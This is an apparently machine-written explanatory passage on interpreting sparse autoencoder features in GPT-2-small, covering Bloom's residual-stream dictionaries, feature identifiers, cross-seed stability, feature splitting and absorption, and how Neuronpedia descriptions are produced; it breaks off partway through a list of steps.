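# Identifying and characterising a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2-small

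## Sparse autoencoders and GPT-2-small

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call each direction a feature. They train SAEs on language models because the models' own units are hard to interpret. A single unit tends to respond to many unrelated things, and a model seems to represent more distinct properties of text than it has units. An SAE feature more often responds to something recognisable. One SAE for GPT-2-small has a feature that seems to fire on short stretches of thanks or apology, and another has one for violence and conflict.

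Training produces each feature as a set of numbers without a name, so people have to work out afterwards what it represents. They can look at the texts on which the feature is active and at how it affects the model's predictions, but these two kinds of evidence may disagree. Much of the public work on this problem uses GPT-2-small, an older model that interpretability researchers have studied at length and that runs on a laptop.

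### The model

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the four sizes of GPT-2 that OpenAI built. OpenAI trained all four on WebText, about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2-small is the smallest. The paper lists it as having 117 million parameters and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card lists 124 million, but both refer to the same model.

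GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A leading space counts as part of the token, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space are different tokens, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation shows. A feature can respond to one and not the other. GPT-2 was trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so a feature's activation on a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

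GPT-2-small represents each token position with a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for the position, then passes through 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. Each block contains an attention layer, whose 12 heads move information between positions, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both read the current vector and add their output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, later blocks can still use what earlier blocks wrote.

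After block 11, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and an output matrix turns it into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. GPT-2 uses the same weights for the output matrix as for the input token embeddings. Multiplying any direction in the residual stream by the output matrix gives that direction's direct effect on the logit of each possible next token.

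### From activations to features

To train an SAE, a researcher picks a hook point, the exact place in the model at which to read the activations, runs a large amount of text through the model, and records the vector x at that place for every token. The SAE then learns to rebuild x from a few active features. In the standard design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, three equations describe the whole thing:

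a_j = ReLU(w_j · (x − b_dec) + b_j)

x̂ = Σ_j a_j d_j + b_dec

x = x̂ + ε

The first equation, the encoder, subtracts a shared offset b_dec from x, takes the dot product of the result with the feature's encoder vector w_j, and adds the feature's own bias b_j. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. This gives a_j, the activation of feature j on this token. The feature "fires" when a_j is above zero. If b_j is negative, the feature fires only when the dot product exceeds |b_j|.

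The second equation is the decoder. Each feature has a decoder direction d_j, a vector of 768 numbers. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the products and adds back the offset to get the reconstruction x̂. Features with zero activation contribute nothing. The error term ε in the third equation is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Because ε is defined as this difference, the third equation holds exactly, so an experimenter can change one feature's contribution and leave everything else in x unchanged.

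Nothing so far makes the activations sparse. With tens of thousands of directions in a 768-dimensional space there are endlessly many ways to add up to the same x, most of which involve a great many features at once. The training loss therefore includes a second term:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j a_j

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total amount of activation multiplied by a constant λ. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most features stay at zero on most tokens.

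The L1 penalty also favours making the remaining activations slightly too small. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing which features were active on each token and then searching for the activation values that best reconstructed x. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were on average larger than those the encoder had produced. Activations in such an SAE are therefore likely to be underestimates, which matters little for deciding when a feature fires but more for measuring how much it contributes.

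Gao and colleagues prefer an alternative called TopK. A TopK encoder computes the same kind of score for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, and in the same test its activations were not biased towards being too small. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is. TopK also affects how a feature should be interpreted, because whether the feature fires depends on how the other features score on that token, and not only on its own encoder as under ReLU.

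### The two sides of a feature

The equations give every feature two vectors. The encoder vector w_j, with the bias, determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction d_j determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it does. In most SAEs for language models the two don't have to be equal, and it is useful for them to differ because decoder directions far outnumber dimensions and therefore overlap. An encoder vector that copied its decoder direction would also respond to other features whose directions overlap with its own.

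Here is an invented example with a two-dimensional residual stream and three features. Let x = (4, 2) and b_dec = (1, 0), so x − b_dec = (3, 2).

| Feature | Encoder w_j | Bias b_j | Score before ReLU | Activation a_j | Decoder d_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

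Features 1 and 2 fire and feature 3 does not. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (3.9, 1.2), and the error term is (4, 2) − (3.9, 1.2) = (0.1, 0.8).

Feature 2's encoder depends only on the second coordinate of x, but its decoder writes to both coordinates. Someone who collected a thousand inputs on which the feature fires would learn that the second coordinate is high on all of them, but not that the feature also writes to the first. Removing feature 2 from the stream would mean subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) from x, which leaves (3.1, 0.8).

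In the same example, the L1 penalty shrinks a_2. With feature 1 held at 2, the squared error is smallest at a_2 = 2.2, but with an L1 penalty of λ = 1 added, the total loss is smallest at a_2 = 1.7. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would keep feature 1 on this token and set feature 2 to zero, even though feature 2's score is well above zero.

### Bloom's dictionaries

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer of a model, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues note in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025). The running example here is a set of twelve SAEs that Joseph Bloom published in February 2024 in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each trained SAE has its own list of features and is called a dictionary. Several groups have since released other dictionaries for GPT-2-small, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi still call Bloom's the "de-facto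 reference release" in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Each of the twelve dictionaries has 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public re-creation of OpenAI's unreleased WebText corpus, in passages of 128 tokens. The dictionaries use ReLU and an L1 penalty, and their encoder and decoder weights are separate. Each dictionary reads the residual stream just before a block. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, the page for the first dictionary, *0-RES-JB*, gives its hook point as the residual stream going into block 0. A "layer 0" feature can therefore depend only on a token and its position, because no block has run yet. The layer-8 dictionary reads the stream after blocks 0 to 7 have written to it, and the layer-11 dictionary reads it just before the last block.

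Bloom reported how well each dictionary reconstructs the stream. Variance explained is the share of the variation in x that x̂ captures. The loss column gives GPT-2-small's prediction loss when x̂ replaces x at that layer only.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Average number of active features per token | Loss after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 3.32 |
| Layer 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 3.45 |
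| Layer 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 3.57 |
| Original model | – | – | 3.3 |

The dictionaries are sparse. At layer 8, about 65 of 24,576 features fire on an average token, or 0.27%. This number rises from layer 0 to layer 8, but part of the rise may be an artefact of training. Activation vectors get longer in later layers, and Bloom used the same L1 setting throughout, so the sparsity penalty was effectively weaker in later layers. About a fifth of the features in the layer-0 dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire. Bloom found no dead features at layers 8 and 11.

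The figures hold only for short passages. One reader who tried to reproduce them on longer texts got much worse losses, but matched Bloom's numbers after cutting the texts to 128 tokens. GPT-2-small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so it is easy to run a dictionary on longer passages than it was trained on.

### What the loss gap means

The loss in the table is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.3 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 3.7%. Replacing the real vector with the layer-8 reconstruction lowers this to about 3.2%, and using the layer-11 reconstruction lowers it to about 2.8%.

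Readers of Bloom's post disagreed about how bad this is. One compared a rise of 0.3 with the gap in loss between two Pythia models, one nearly seven times the size of the other. Another replied that the Pythia losses come from a different corpus and tokenizer, so the comparison is only a guess, though probably not far off. Bloom conceded that "pretty good" should have read "pretty good as compared to our previous results".

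Some papers place the loss on a scale from 0% (the model with its activations set to zero) to 100% (the intact model). This score is best ignored, because setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Bloom warns in the training log, the Weights & Biases report *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, that the score inflates the apparent quality for this reason. A much larger SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, but the loss after reconstruction was that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

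The gap means that the error term ε contains information the model uses, since removing pure noise would not harm the predictions. Even an accurate description of a single feature covers only one part of x̂. Some of the same concept may be in the error term, and a concept that matters for a given sentence may have no feature in the dictionary. Variance explained is a poor guide to how much the error affects the predictions. The layer-11 dictionary explains slightly more of the variance than the layer-8 one but harms the predictions more, because squared error weights every direction in x equally, while the predictions depend more on some directions than others.

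The gap is also an average over many tokens. A commenter on Bloom's post who had run a similar test on one layer of GPT-2-small recalled that the loss stayed about the same on most samples but was much worse on a long tail of them. Anyone who relies on a dictionary for particular prompts would benefit from measuring the loss on those prompts.

A deeper disagreement is whether a dictionary with such a loss gap has found the quantities that the model really computes with. One side in the discussion argued that it probably has not. Almost any decomposition reconstructs well on a narrow enough set of texts, so good results on one task prove little unless the dictionary also does well across all text. The other side replied that explaining a narrow task, or monitoring a model for some behaviour, does not require a competitive loss. The answer seems to depend on the claim. Anyone can check whether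 a feature fires on apologies by running the encoder on text, whatever the loss gap is. But if the claim is that the model uses the feature to predict what comes after an apology, the gap is a reason to doubt it until somebody has intervened on the feature and seen what changes.

### The indirect-object task

Many such interventions on GPT-2-small use a task called indirect object identification. Each prompt introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of something, and stops just before naming the receiver, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary".

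Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, score GPT-2-small by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a success rate of only 79.7% on 300 prompts of their own. They counted a prompt as a success only if the first word the model generated was the correct name, so "the" or "his" counted as a failure, while the logit difference ignores every word except the two names.

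## What a feature index identifies

Bloom's layer-0 and layer-8 dictionaries each contain a feature with index 2896, but the two features are unrelated. The layer-0 feature responds to the name "Heath". Neuronpedia lists its activation density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.016%. A feature's logit weight on a token measures how strongly its decoder direction directly promotes that token as the next one. For this feature, the logit weight is 4.21 on " Heath" and at most 1.03 on any other token.

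The layer-8 feature fires on 0.711% of tokens, about 44 times as often. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of it, "mentions of current events and people" and "punctuations and formatting symbols indicative of written text structure", which have little in common. Its highest logit weights are on "HAEL" (0.99), " Rodrigo" (0.95) and " Mr" (0.93). It is clearly not a feature for "Heath", but settling what it represents takes more evidence. It appears later as a worked case.

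The index is only a row number. The encoder vectors start as random numbers, and what each row ends up responding to depends on those starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that anyone can shuffle a trained dictionary. Moving each feature's encoder vector, bias and decoder direction together to a new position leaves the SAE's function and features unchanged, because the order of the terms in Σ_j a_j d_j does not affect the sum. There is therefore no reason to expect features 2895 and 2897 to resemble feature 2896.

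A layer-8 feature may still have a very similar counterpart at layer 7. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many features pass through from one layer to the next. The counterpart will normally have a different index, so finding it means comparing decoder directions.

### The dictionaries on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists eight releases for the model, six of which contain SAEs. In the hook-point names below, `resid_pre` means the residual stream just before a block and `resid_post` means the stream just after it. `attn_out` and `mlp_out` are the vectors that the block's attention layer and MLP, respectively, add to the stream. Dashes mark settings that the release listings leave out.

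| Release | Release name | Hook point | Features per dictionary | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | gpt2sm-oai-2023 | "MLP Post" | – | – |
| Bloom, February 2024 | gpt2sm-res-jb | `resid_pre`, blocks 0 to 11 | 24,576 | ReLU |
| Attention SAE paper, March 2024 | gpt2sm-kk | attention output | – | – |
| Apollo Research, May 2024 | gpt2sm-apollojt | `resid_pre`, block 6 | 46,080 | ReLU |
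| OpenAI, June 2024 | gpt2sm-oai-2024 | `resid_post`, `attn_out`, `mlp_out` | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK |
| Bloom, feature splitting, July 2024 | gpt2sm-rfs-jb | `resid_pre`, block 8 | 768 to 98,304 | ReLU |
| ICA Lens, November 2026 | icalens | – | – | none (signed scores) |
| MLP Neurons, November 2026 | neurons | the model's own MLP units | – | – |

The Apollo row gives the configuration that Neuronpedia shows for one layer-6 dictionary, "Residual Similar CE Local". OpenAI's 2024 release is the suite of GPT-2-small SAEs that Gao and colleagues published with their TopK paper. For OpenAI's earlier release, Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* gives the hook point only as "MLP Post", which suggests the 3,072 units inside each MLP rather than the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. If so, each decoder direction has 3,072 numbers, and the output matrix does not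 apply to it directly.

The two newest entries, MLP Neurons and ICA Lens, are not SAEs. An index under MLP Neurons refers to one of GPT-2-small's own units. ICA Lens uses independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from a bell curve. According to the project's site, *ICA Lens*, a direction that responds selectively to certain words or topics produces this kind of distribution. ICA scores can be negative, so the rule "fires when above zero" does not apply to them. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, warn that a component's number is specific to one layer and one fitted set of components, so, like an SAE feature's index, it does not identify the same thing in another layer or set.

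Different dictionaries can share a layer and a width, so giving both does not identify one. Bloom released two that read the residual stream before block 8 and have 24,576 features each, the main layer-8 dictionary and a feature-splitting one. Neuronpedia describes index 5403 in the feature-splitting dictionary as "artwork details such as dimensions, materials used, and pricing". That description is not evidence about index 5403 in the main dictionary. Neuronpedia shows no description for index 5403 in OpenAI's layer-8 dictionary, and a reader could easily supply one from another dictionary by mistake. A Hugging Face model card titled *SAE* describes another layer-8 dictionary with 24,576 features, a TopK one with k = 32.

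Even the published training settings may not distinguish two dictionaries. Bloom's model card for the main release, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 300 million training tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same three values for a set of layer-8 dictionaries that matches the feature-splitting release. Yet the main dictionary averages about 65 active features per token, while the 24,576-feature dictionary in that set averages 43. Either the training differed in a way not covered by these settings, or the two averages come from different text.

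### Before block 8 and after block 7

The residual stream vector between blocks 7 and 8 has two names, `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. Bloom numbers a residual dictionary by the block after the vector it reads, while OpenAI uses the block before. OpenAI's "layer 7" residual dictionary on Neuronpedia therefore reads the same vector as Bloom's "layer 8" dictionary.

| Position in the residual stream | Bloom's number | OpenAI's number |
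|---|---|---|
| Before block 0 | 0 | – |
| Between blocks 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between blocks 7 and 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Between blocks 8 and 9 | 9 | 8 |

Feeding the residual stream after block 8 into Bloom's layer-8 dictionary will probably not produce an error message or obvious nonsense. The vector has the right length and differs from the correct input only by what block 8 added, so many features will fire roughly where they should. But the activations will be wrong, and a feature that depends on fine differences may not fire or may fire in the wrong places.

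Feature indices are not comparable between dictionaries, even when the hook points match. Bloom's layer-8 dictionary and OpenAI's layer-7 dictionary take the same vector as input, but they were trained separately and have 24,576 and 32,768 features respectively.

### The full identifier

A full identifier has five parts. For the "Heath" feature they are:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt2-small |
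| Dictionary release | gpt2sm-res-jb |
| Layer | 0 (0-res-jb on Neuronpedia) |
| Hook point | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| Index | 2896 |

The model, dictionary name and index (gpt2-small, 0-res-jb, 2896) are enough to identify a feature on Neuronpedia, because the dictionary name implies the rest. The hook point is still worth including, because it removes the off-by-one ambiguity for readers who know only OpenAI's numbering. References to the feature-splitting release also need the width, because all of its dictionaries share a hook point. Neuronpedia's name for the dictionary with 24,576 features, 8-res_fs24576-jb, includes the width.

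### Checking that the right feature is loaded

The surest check is to reproduce a published activation. Neuronpedia's feature pages show text snippets with the feature's activation on each token, so anyone with the weights can run the same text and compare:

1. Load the dictionary and confirm that its hook point and number of features match the feature's page.
2. Load GPT-2-small with the weight preprocessing that the dictionary's configuration asks for.
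3. Take one published snippet, with as much of the text before it as the page gives, and add a start-of-text token if the configuration calls for one.
4. Read the activations at the hook point, run the encoder, and compare the chosen feature's value with the published one.

Weight preprocessing matters because different tools produce different activations for the same model. Leask and colleagues took their GPT-2 activations from TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's internals. Its usual loading settings change GPT-2's weights so that the 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector average zero. The model's predictions stay the same because each normalisation step subtracts the average. But the SAE takes its input x from the stream before that step, so the preprocessing changes x.

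In the earlier two-dimensional example, x was (4, 2), and features 1 and 2 fired. Subtracting the average of 3 turns x into (1, −1), and subtracting b_dec = (1, 0) leaves (0, −1). The three scores are now −1, −1.5 and −1.5, so no feature fires. In 768 dimensions the damage is usually smaller and therefore harder to notice.

Many tools put the start-of-text token, which GPT-2 uses to separate documents, in front of every prompt. This moves each later token along by one position and gives the attention heads one more place to read from, so activations can change at every layer. Running a snippet cut from the middle of a passage can also change activations. Neuronpedia ran its dashboards on passages of 128 tokens, and at layer 8 a token's activation may depend on words that the snippet leaves out.

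If the computed activation matches the published value to the last digit, the index, hook point and preprocessing are almost certainly right. Checking a second snippet and a text on which the feature should not fire makes a coincidental match even less likely. A value that is close but wrong suggests a problem with the preprocessing or the start-of-text token, or missing context. If the feature does not fire on its own top snippet, the wrong dictionary is the more likely cause.

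A quicker test, which needs no text, is to multiply the decoder direction of the supposed "Heath" feature by the output matrix. The token " Heath" should score far above every other token. This test confirms the row, but it cannot detect a mistake in how the activations reach the encoder.

### What changes with another training run

A full identifier picks out one unit of one trained SAE. It does not show whether a second training run would have produced the same unit, which affects how much a description of the feature applies to GPT-2-small rather than only to that SAE.

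Researchers usually test this by comparing directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose pair every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They do this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both.

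The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two "shared" features can therefore differ quite a lot in what they write to the residual stream.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a model roughly the size of GPT-2-small. Both SAEs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights, but they shared only 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features each and different seeds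 shared 30% of their features.

Some of the features that failed to recur were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it fired. The feature matched with it in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A clear, accurate description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the feature.

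These figures come from other models, and the design of the SAE makes a large difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

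| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The first row is the closest to Bloom's layer-8 dictionary in design and sparsity. Its 81% overlap fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that, on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. They also cite earlier work in which over 90% of features recurred across seeds in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the paper behind Apollo's dictionaries, reports that its training runs at layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust to a change of seed. But Bloom's dictionaries are 1.5 times the size of those in the table,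 and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The 81% is therefore a reasonable guide to how often Bloom's features would recur, but not a measurement of it.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one group found 42% and the other 75%. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match as well, their dictionaries were twice as large, and the model and hook point differed. The pairing method is probably not the reason, since each group tried a version of the other's method and got nearly the same matches. More training does not explain the gap either, because it increases overlap and the SAEs with the lower figure had eight times as many training tokens.

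Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in their TopK SAEs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing a set of unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing a set of stable ones a quarter the size. This is an average, so the few features with the largest ablation effects may be exceptions.

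As a control, the same group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Checking whether a feature recurs across seeds therefore provides evidence that can't be obtained from a description score. This check requires training at least one more SAE on the same activations, which few people who look up a single feature will have done.

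### Larger dictionaries and finer features

The size of the dictionary also affects what its features represent, independently of the seed. A single feature in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. In one early case, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for stretches that encoded ordinary text.

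Bloom's feature-splitting release allows this comparison on GPT-2-small. Leask, Bloom and colleagues used eight dictionaries for the stream before block 8, with sizes doubling from 768 features to 98,304. As the dictionaries grew, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

One experiment tested what the extra features were doing by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the new feature duplicates information already in the dictionary, so the reconstruction includes it twice. A threshold of about 0.7 on maximum decoder cosine similarity separated the two cases fairly well.

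Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 have no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary is only about 0.3. On texts where it fires, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rises from 2.70 to 3.29. Other features are almost unchanged between the two dictionaries. For example, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.99 fire strongly on the same texts and promote similar tokens.

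Larger dictionaries also combine concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty rewards this, although "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

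Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about 4 of its own 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

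However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition leaves much of the average feature unexplained. Some of the remainder may be specific to Einstein. The decomposition also covers only what a feature writes to the residual stream. The encoder may fire only on Einstein, in which case "Einstein" still correctly describes when the feature is active. But the feature can't be treated as an indivisible unit of GPT-2-small, given the decomposition. In a smaller dictionary, the same text might activate separate features for scientists and for Germany, with no Einstein feature.

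### When a specific feature replaces a general one

The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in a feature that are easier to overlook. The feature can look general and match its description on hundreds of examples, yet stay inactive on particular words that fit the description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption because a more specific feature has absorbed the general feature's role on those words.

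The researchers' main example comes from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with the letter S but not on " short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. To find which feature supplied the first-letter information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction that represents "starts with S". Feature 1085's decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on " short" as feature 6510 does on other tokens, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of feature 1085's direction,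 removing the feature had no significant effect.

Training would favour this because it lowers the L1 penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. An ordinary word starting with S gives x = s, and the word "short" gives x = s + h. With one feature for each direction, "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has the decoder direction (s + h)/√2, it can fire alone at strength √2. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

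For this to work, the general feature must not activate on "short". An encoder vector of s − h achieves this, because its dot product with x is 1 for an ordinary S word and 0 for "short". The decoder direction is still s, so the logit weights and most of the activating texts would not reveal this exception.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with an SAE trained on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only together with another, absorption appeared only in that pair. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. The models included Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B but not GPT-2. Bloom's GPT-2-small dictionaries have the L1 penalty that produces absorption in the example above, so it would be surprising if they showed none, but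 the rate could be quite different.

A good test of a feature's description is to try words that fit it but do not appear among the top examples. If the feature does not fire on one of them, the next step is to check which other features do. A narrow feature for that word would suggest absorption, in which case the general description is right but incomplete.

The chosen level of sparsity can also cause an SAE to mix features that tend to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE restricted to 5 active features mixed related features together, which lowered its reconstruction error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 correct directions under the same restriction. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well with few active features even when those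 features are wrong. The paper argues, based on the artificial data and on Gemma and Llama models, that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. If the same holds for GPT-2-small, Bloom's two layer-8 dictionaries, which average 65 and 43 active features, may differ in what their features mean as well as in how they number them.

### Days of the week

Some properties cannot be represented by a single feature, even in principle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found examples in Bloom's dictionaries. They grouped features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and plotted the results. At layer 7 of GPT-2-small, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the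 twentieth century.

A circle spans two dimensions, but each SAE feature can only add one direction, never subtract it. Two features at right angles could together represent a quarter of the circle. A point halfway between them would need both, at a strength of about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a third feature pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. The sparsity penalty increases with total strength, so it favours several features spread around the circle, each covering part of it.

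An index from such a group identifies one piece of the representation. The feature's top examples might all contain "Tuesday", and "Tuesday" would be a fair description of when it fires. But that description omits the order of the days, which exists only in the features' positions relative to one another. Studying how GPT-2-small represents weekdays would require listing every feature in the group by index and analysing them together.

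It is less certain that GPT-2-small uses the circle for anything. Engels and colleagues intervened on similar circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that they matter for questions such as which day comes a given number of days later. The GPT-2 result covers only the geometry of the activations. The shape itself is also in dispute for larger models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it in Llama-3.1-8B using sentences that hedge between two days, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday.

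### Features that vary within a stable space

If a property occupies several dimensions, SAEs from two training runs can represent it equally well with different features. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of the features recur under the 0.7 rule.

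Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable features effectively filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The smaller region occupied by the unstable features was largely the same from run to run. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

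They then built artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but features in the shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared low-dimensional space is therefore enough to produce unstable features, though the researchers note that this does not prove every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

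A feature that does not reappear in a second dictionary may therefore still have an equivalent there, spread over several indices. One way to look for it is to check whether the decoder directions of a few features that fire on the same texts add up to approximately the original direction. If they do, both dictionaries capture the same representation in GPT-2-small but divide it differently among their features.

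## How public descriptions are written and scored

A language model usually writes the short phrase at the top of a feature's Neuronpedia page after reading a small sample of text on which the feature fires. The model usually isn't given any of the SAE's weights, so the phrase is a guess about what activates the feature. Sometimes another language model has tested the guess and scored it.

### From activations to a phrase

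Producing a description takes four steps, and scoring it adds a fifth:

1. Run a large body of text through GPT-2-small and the SAE, and record the feature's activation on every token. For Bloom's dictionaries, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, about 3.1 million tokens in all.
2. Pick some snippets in which the feature fires.
3. Mark the tokens in each snippet with their activations.
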